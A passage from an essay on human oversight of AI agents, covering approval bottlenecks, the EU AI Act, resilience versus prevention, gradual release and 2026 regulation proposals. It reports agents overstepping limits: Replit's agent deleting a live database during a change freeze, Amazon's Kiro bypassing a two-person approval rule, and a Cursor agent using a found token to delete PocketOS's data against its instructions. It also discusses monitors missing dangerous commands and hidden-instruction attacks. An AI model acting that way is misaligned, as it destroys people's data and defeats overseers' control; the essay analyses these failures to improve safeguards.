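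Waymo did not say how many requests there were or how long the cars waited, but a queue can form quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10, so they are idle three-quarters of the time. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

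The shop could face the same problem. Its two supervisors can easily keep up with approving refunds above £100 when customers complain independently. But if the courier's tracking feed marks a thousand expensive parcels as lost one morning, the refunds will all need approval at once. Late refunds do little harm compared with a car stuck at a junction, which can block an ambulance.

More staff might not have been enough in San Francisco. A post from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so staff who helped each car separately might have struggled to clear the jam. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of cars could lose contact with their remote staff during an earthquake, flood or fire. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San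 Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. After the power cut, it decided to send its cars information about outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. The change was meant to make the cars safer by making them less dependent on a human check. That seems reasonable, because waiting for approval is a safe default only if the system can wait somewhere safe.

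### Authority and willingness

A supervisor's refusal has no effect if the agent can go ahead anyway. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. In July 2025, a programming agent made by Replit deleted a firm's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out only afterwards. The same year, Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's high-level access while fixing a bug. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

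People had forbidden the first action and had not approved the second, but the software let both agents act. Human authority therefore has to be enforced through permissions as well as stated in instructions. The study also found that the same person may be able to stop an agent or undo its actions in one set-up but not in another that uses the same model. The study's databases record failures that attracted publicity, so they can't be used to estimate how often supervisors are unable to intervene in these ways.

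Supervisors' willingness to act is harder to measure, but users' settings offer some evidence. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off its permission checks or told it to stop asking about a type of command. This is understandable, since every request interrupts their work and nearly all are harmless. Employers can also discourage supervisors from acting. At the company that wanted to double its output, a reviewer who rejected a pull request was reducing the number management wanted to raise. He et al. do not show that this influenced anyone, but a firm that wants its reviewers to reject pull requests when necessary should probably not judge them by how many are approved.

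The opposite can happen too. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual control. She thought skill mattered to people's status and sense of achievement, and that watching a machine was among the worst kinds of job because it was very boring but carried great responsibility.

### Article 14 and Green's criticism

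European law will soon require human supervision of many AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

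These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other safety laws. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need were late.

The Act deals fairly directly with noticing, understanding and authority. It is vaguer about how much time an overseer needs for each decision, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company might have an overseer who understands the system and a working stop button, and still miss most errors.

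In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. He argued that the policies therefore do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can adopt a tool that nobody would trust by itself, point to the official who checks its output, and blame that official when the tool fails. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

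Green's argument is strongest when a system is allowed mainly because a person supervises it. It is weaker against the AI Act as a whole, which also requires risk management, testing and record-keeping for high-risk systems. A supervisor who catches few errors may still be worth having, because people whose claims a machine has refused need someone to appeal to, and that person can spend an hour on a single case.

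His demand for evidence is easy to meet, at least for common decisions. Using the method from Anthropic's experiment, the shop could slip 50 invented false claims a month into its supervisors' queue and count how many they catch. If they caught seven, the managers would know that the supervisors' approval isn't much of a safeguard.

### Making better use of people

Better screens can help supervisors notice and understand problems. Bainbridge recommended showing operators the values a process should have beside its actual values. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can regain control of the process. The shop could similarly show a supervisor the courier's record beside the claim, instead of only the agent's summary, and warn her if the agent is suddenly paying twice as many claims as usual.

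Practice also helps. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in every shift, or training them on a simulator if that was impractical. The shop's supervisors could answer twenty ordinary complaints a day themselves. But for failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

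Another remedy is to ask for fewer, more important approvals. Claude Code's users rejected only 3 percent of individual requests but 39 percent of the plans it presented before starting work. The higher rate suggests that users were reading the plans. It does not show that they would catch a dangerous one, because they may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste. However, the agent may depart from an approved plan, or the harmful step may be too small a detail to appear in it.

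Automated review can handle routine decisions, since it doesn't get bored. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. If an agent service ran a million commands a day and one in 10,000 was dangerous, about 11 dangerous commands would get through daily.

Willison worries more about attackers who hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with automated review. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4 percent. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so the upper limit is closer to 4 percent if runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. An automated reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the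 agent, as one of Anthropic's monitors did when it mistook a real attack for a simulation.

That leaves people to decide which tools and data an agent can use, how much it can spend, and when it has to ask for permission. They can make these decisions before the agent starts, when no requests are waiting and they can consult colleagues. There is little direct evidence on this division of labour. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI system in advance. In those three, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

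People can also set the scope carelessly. By June 2026, about half of the programmers who used Claude Code from the command line had written standing rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic's automated mode now suspends the broadest rules while it runs. The shop could guard against the same habit by making every exception a supervisor grants the agent expire after a week.

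## Preventing failures or recovering from them

An exception that expires after a week limits the harm from a bad decision even if nobody recognises the decision as bad. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished between anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, and resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He thought anticipation worked best when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. Otherwise he mostly preferred resilience, because spending money on dangers that never arrive leaves less for those that do.

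Suppose the kitchen shop has £10,000 to spend on safety. It can think of 100 possible failures and expects one of them this year, but doesn't know which. Each would cost £20,000, and preventing any one of them costs £1,000. If the shop prevents ten, it has a one in ten chance of stopping the failure that would have happened, which saves £2,000 on average. If it instead spends the money on delayed payments and a quick way to restore earlier versions of its software, and these halve the damage from any failure, it saves £10,000.

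In this example, prevention is better only when the chance of having guarded against the right failure is greater than the share of the damage that recovery can undo. If the shop could narrow its list to ten failures, prevention would save the whole £20,000. Prevention is also better when the damage is permanent, such as a burned arm that a refund can't heal. Damage can also grow before recovery begins. If it doubles every hour, a team that takes four hours to respond will have sixteen times as much to repair.

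### Gradual release and rollback

In a gradual release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users, watches for trouble, and then gives it to more. Suppose a chatbot service handles a million sessions a day, and its new version has a fault that harms the user in one session in 1,000. One harmed user in 20 reports it. At the first report, the company stops extending the release, then takes a day to confirm the fault and withdraw the new version.

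| Share of users with the new version | Harmed sessions a day | Average time to first report | Harmed before first report | Harmed during the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2 days | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 10% | 100 | 4.8 hours | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 29 minutes | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |

On average, the fault harms 20 sessions before anyone reports it, whatever the size of the release. A small release reduces only the harm done while the staff respond.

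If the company spends one day at 1 percent and one day at 10 percent before releasing to everyone, it has a 39 percent chance of getting a report on the first day and will almost certainly get one by the end of the second. The average harm is about 88 sessions, compared with 1,020 for a launch to everyone at once. Spending six days at 1 percent would reduce the average to about 35, but most users would wait longer for any improvements.

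Automatic rollback shortens the response instead. The company keeps the old version ready, chooses a warning sign such as a rise in complaints, and has software switch back when it passes a threshold. If this took five minutes, even a launch to everyone would harm fewer than 25 sessions. But restoring the old software does not recall emails or refunds that the faulty version has already sent.

Gradual release is less useful to a small firm. A 1 percent release would cover only ten of the kitchen shop's claims each week, so a fault that affects one claim in 1,000 would appear about once every two years.

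Both methods also depend on somebody noticing the fault. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system built on language models. They went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In one, the software saved an error page where news should have been. The model then wrote a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, which the system sent to its user as a routine digest. A rollback program that checks for crashes would have missed this fault because the system was still running.

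Wu examined 15 of the incidents and found that the system's automated checks had prevented none of them, but that checks added afterwards would block 87 percent of repeats. The first result is weak evidence for learning from failures over predicting them, because Wu included only failures that had reached users while the checks showed nothing wrong, which almost guaranteed a prevention rate near zero. The 87 percent is more informative, although it comes from one system whose own operators did the grading.

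### Containing damage nobody has noticed

Other curbs work before anyone detects a fault. An hourly spending limit gives the simplest guarantee, because the most the shop can lose is the limit times the number of hours until somebody notices. At £500 an hour, a fault that starts when the supervisors go home and runs for 14 hours can cost at most £7,000. Permission limits restrict which actions an agent can take. Isolation separates parts of a system so that a fault in one cannot reach the others, for example by keeping a test copy of the shop's database away from the live one.

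Backups allow recovery from damage that these limits don't prevent. They need to be recent and stored where the same fault can't reach them. Somebody also has to practise restoring them, since backups, like any other part of the system, can fail without anyone noticing. Wu found that 67 of the assistant's automated checks had been running empty commands for months, and now deliberately breaks parts of the system to confirm that the checks respond.

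### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its live database, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that its login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

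The agent searched for a token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent ran one command, which took nine seconds to delete the volume and the backups kept with it. Its instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

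PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Several ordinary curbs would have stopped or contained this:

| Curb | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| A token that could only manage web addresses | Railway would have refused the command |
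| Live credentials kept away from the agent's test work | The agent would have had no token to use |
| A 48-hour delay on every deletion | PocketOS could have cancelled it the same afternoon |
| A nightly backup with another company | PocketOS would have lost a day of bookings at most |

None of them required anyone to predict that an agent would respond to a login problem by deleting a database. Gradual release and a spending cap would not have helped, because a single deletion did the damage and cost nothing.

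Railway already had the 48-hour delay, but only for people who clicked "delete" on its website. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that commands sent by software took effect immediately. Another customer had apparently lost a database this way on about 13 April. A Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway extended the delay to software commands only after the PocketOS case.

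The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit which projects a token can reach, but perhaps not what it can do there. If they don't limit actions, even a narrower token for managing the live site's web addresses might have been able to delete the site's data.

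PocketOS recovered all its data, according to a message from Crane dated 27 April and quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway keeps separate copies for disasters such as a fire at a data centre. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, it still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, which suggests that it had not practised restoring a customer's deleted volume from those copies.

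### Whether advanced AI allows a second try

The rental firms had problems for a weekend, and then Railway fixed the flaw. People disagree about whether there will also be a chance to fix flaws after much more capable AI fails.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think aligning models and restricting access will not be enough. They also think people and organisations change slowly, which will limit how quickly AI transforms society. Two of them argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, however large its effects.

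A recent discovery in cryptography offers an example of resilience. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so there may be time to replace the standards, and cryptographers have formed an emergency group to review the problem. But that time exists because Anthropic disclosed the attack. New standards also will not restore the privacy of encrypted medical records that someone has already copied and later learns to read.

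The case against relying on recovery is that some failures might leave nobody able to recover. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) point out that after past disasters such as the loss of Challenger, investigators could explain what happened and institutions could reform. But a large enough AI failure might be irreversible, or too hard to understand for anyone to learn from. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, warn that even a perfectly aligned AI far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control".

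Much depends on whether AI starts to improve itself faster than people can respond. In Kapoor and colleagues' first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, which suggests that the agents could not yet do open-ended research alone. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. These findings are compatible because a tool can double the speed of research even if it cannot replace the researchers.

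Resilience is probably a better use of effort than prevention against the many failures that will be local and repairable. It doesn't justify skipping prevention for the few that might not be, even if they are unlikely and nobody can describe them exactly. However, preventing an unknown failure usually means restricting the whole activity, which gives up a lot for little protection if the danger turns out to be small.

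### Amodei's plan

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed restrictions of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The proposed law has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. VandeHei and Allen report that, under the proposal, the government could block training or releases, and companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next.

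The waiting period limits how often models can help build their successors. If each model has to wait 60 days before it starts helping, there can be at most six successors a year, however fast the building becomes, and a 90-day wait allows at most four. People could use the time to test the new model and prepare for what it can do, so the wait serves both anticipation and resilience.

Amodei considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that AI has great benefits and can be built safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but criticise those who treat it as the main way to keep society safe.

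Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year. The Straits Times sees the gap as a sign of commercial pressure, although Amodei says the period may get longer. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. This is a fair objection to applying every rule to every model, but a weaker one to rules that cover only the most advanced models. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

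Others doubt that AI companies should have so much influence over the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responding to Amodei's earlier essay in September, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, especially as Anthropic was winning the race. In the same month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to the Senate to demand binding standards set by government, not companies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that a draft law Anthropic had circulated in October might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model's release. The November plan calls for legal powers to block models, which answers part of this criticism, but the details of any bill will matter more than the essay.

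As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three serious proposals to regulate advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Democrats take control of both houses in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), so the next Congress may treat the proposals differently.

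### How success weakens precautions

Precautions can also weaken inside the companies that adopt them. Barkett and colleagues apply the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance, in which people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes normal. Engineers had seen damaged seals on shuttle flights before Challenger's last launch. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve, until those who wanted to delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

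The shuttles' safe returns were weak evidence that later flights would be safe. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still be a 38 percent chance of completing 24 flights safely, the number flown before Challenger's final flight. The shop could also mistake a lack of trouble for evidence of safety. If it raised its £500 cap by 10 percent after every month without trouble, the cap could reach almost £1,570 in a year, though the managers might never have agreed to triple it in one step.

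Barkett and colleagues recommend that a gradual release advance only on positive evidence of safety, and that the people who can halt it be independent of those under pressure to ship. In the chatbot example, a day without reports at 1 percent would not be enough evidence, because a faulty version has a 61 percent chance of getting through that day without a report.

They concede that they cannot prove such drift is happening at AI companies. They chose three famous disasters, which show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Also, a company that relaxes a rule may have learned that the rule was unnecessary. They suggest checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety findings or after moves by competitors.

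### Repairs that cause new failures

Rushed recovery carries its own risks. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reported that organisations were racing to patch security flaws that AI had found, and that such patches can themselves cause faults. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on this patching. There was no evidence that the outages were connected, so patching may not have caused the others.

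Even careful repairs can introduce serious faults when there are many of them. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its recent delay. If one repair in 1,000 introduced a serious new fault, the repairs would have added about 18. Releasing each repair gradually would help catch these faults but leave most machines open to attack for longer. A company therefore has to weigh how likely attackers are to use the original flaw in the next few days against how much damage a bad patch could do.

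The PocketOS deletion was an attempted repair. Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. When a new version fails, going back to the old one is usually a safer first step than writing a fix, because people already know how the old version behaves.
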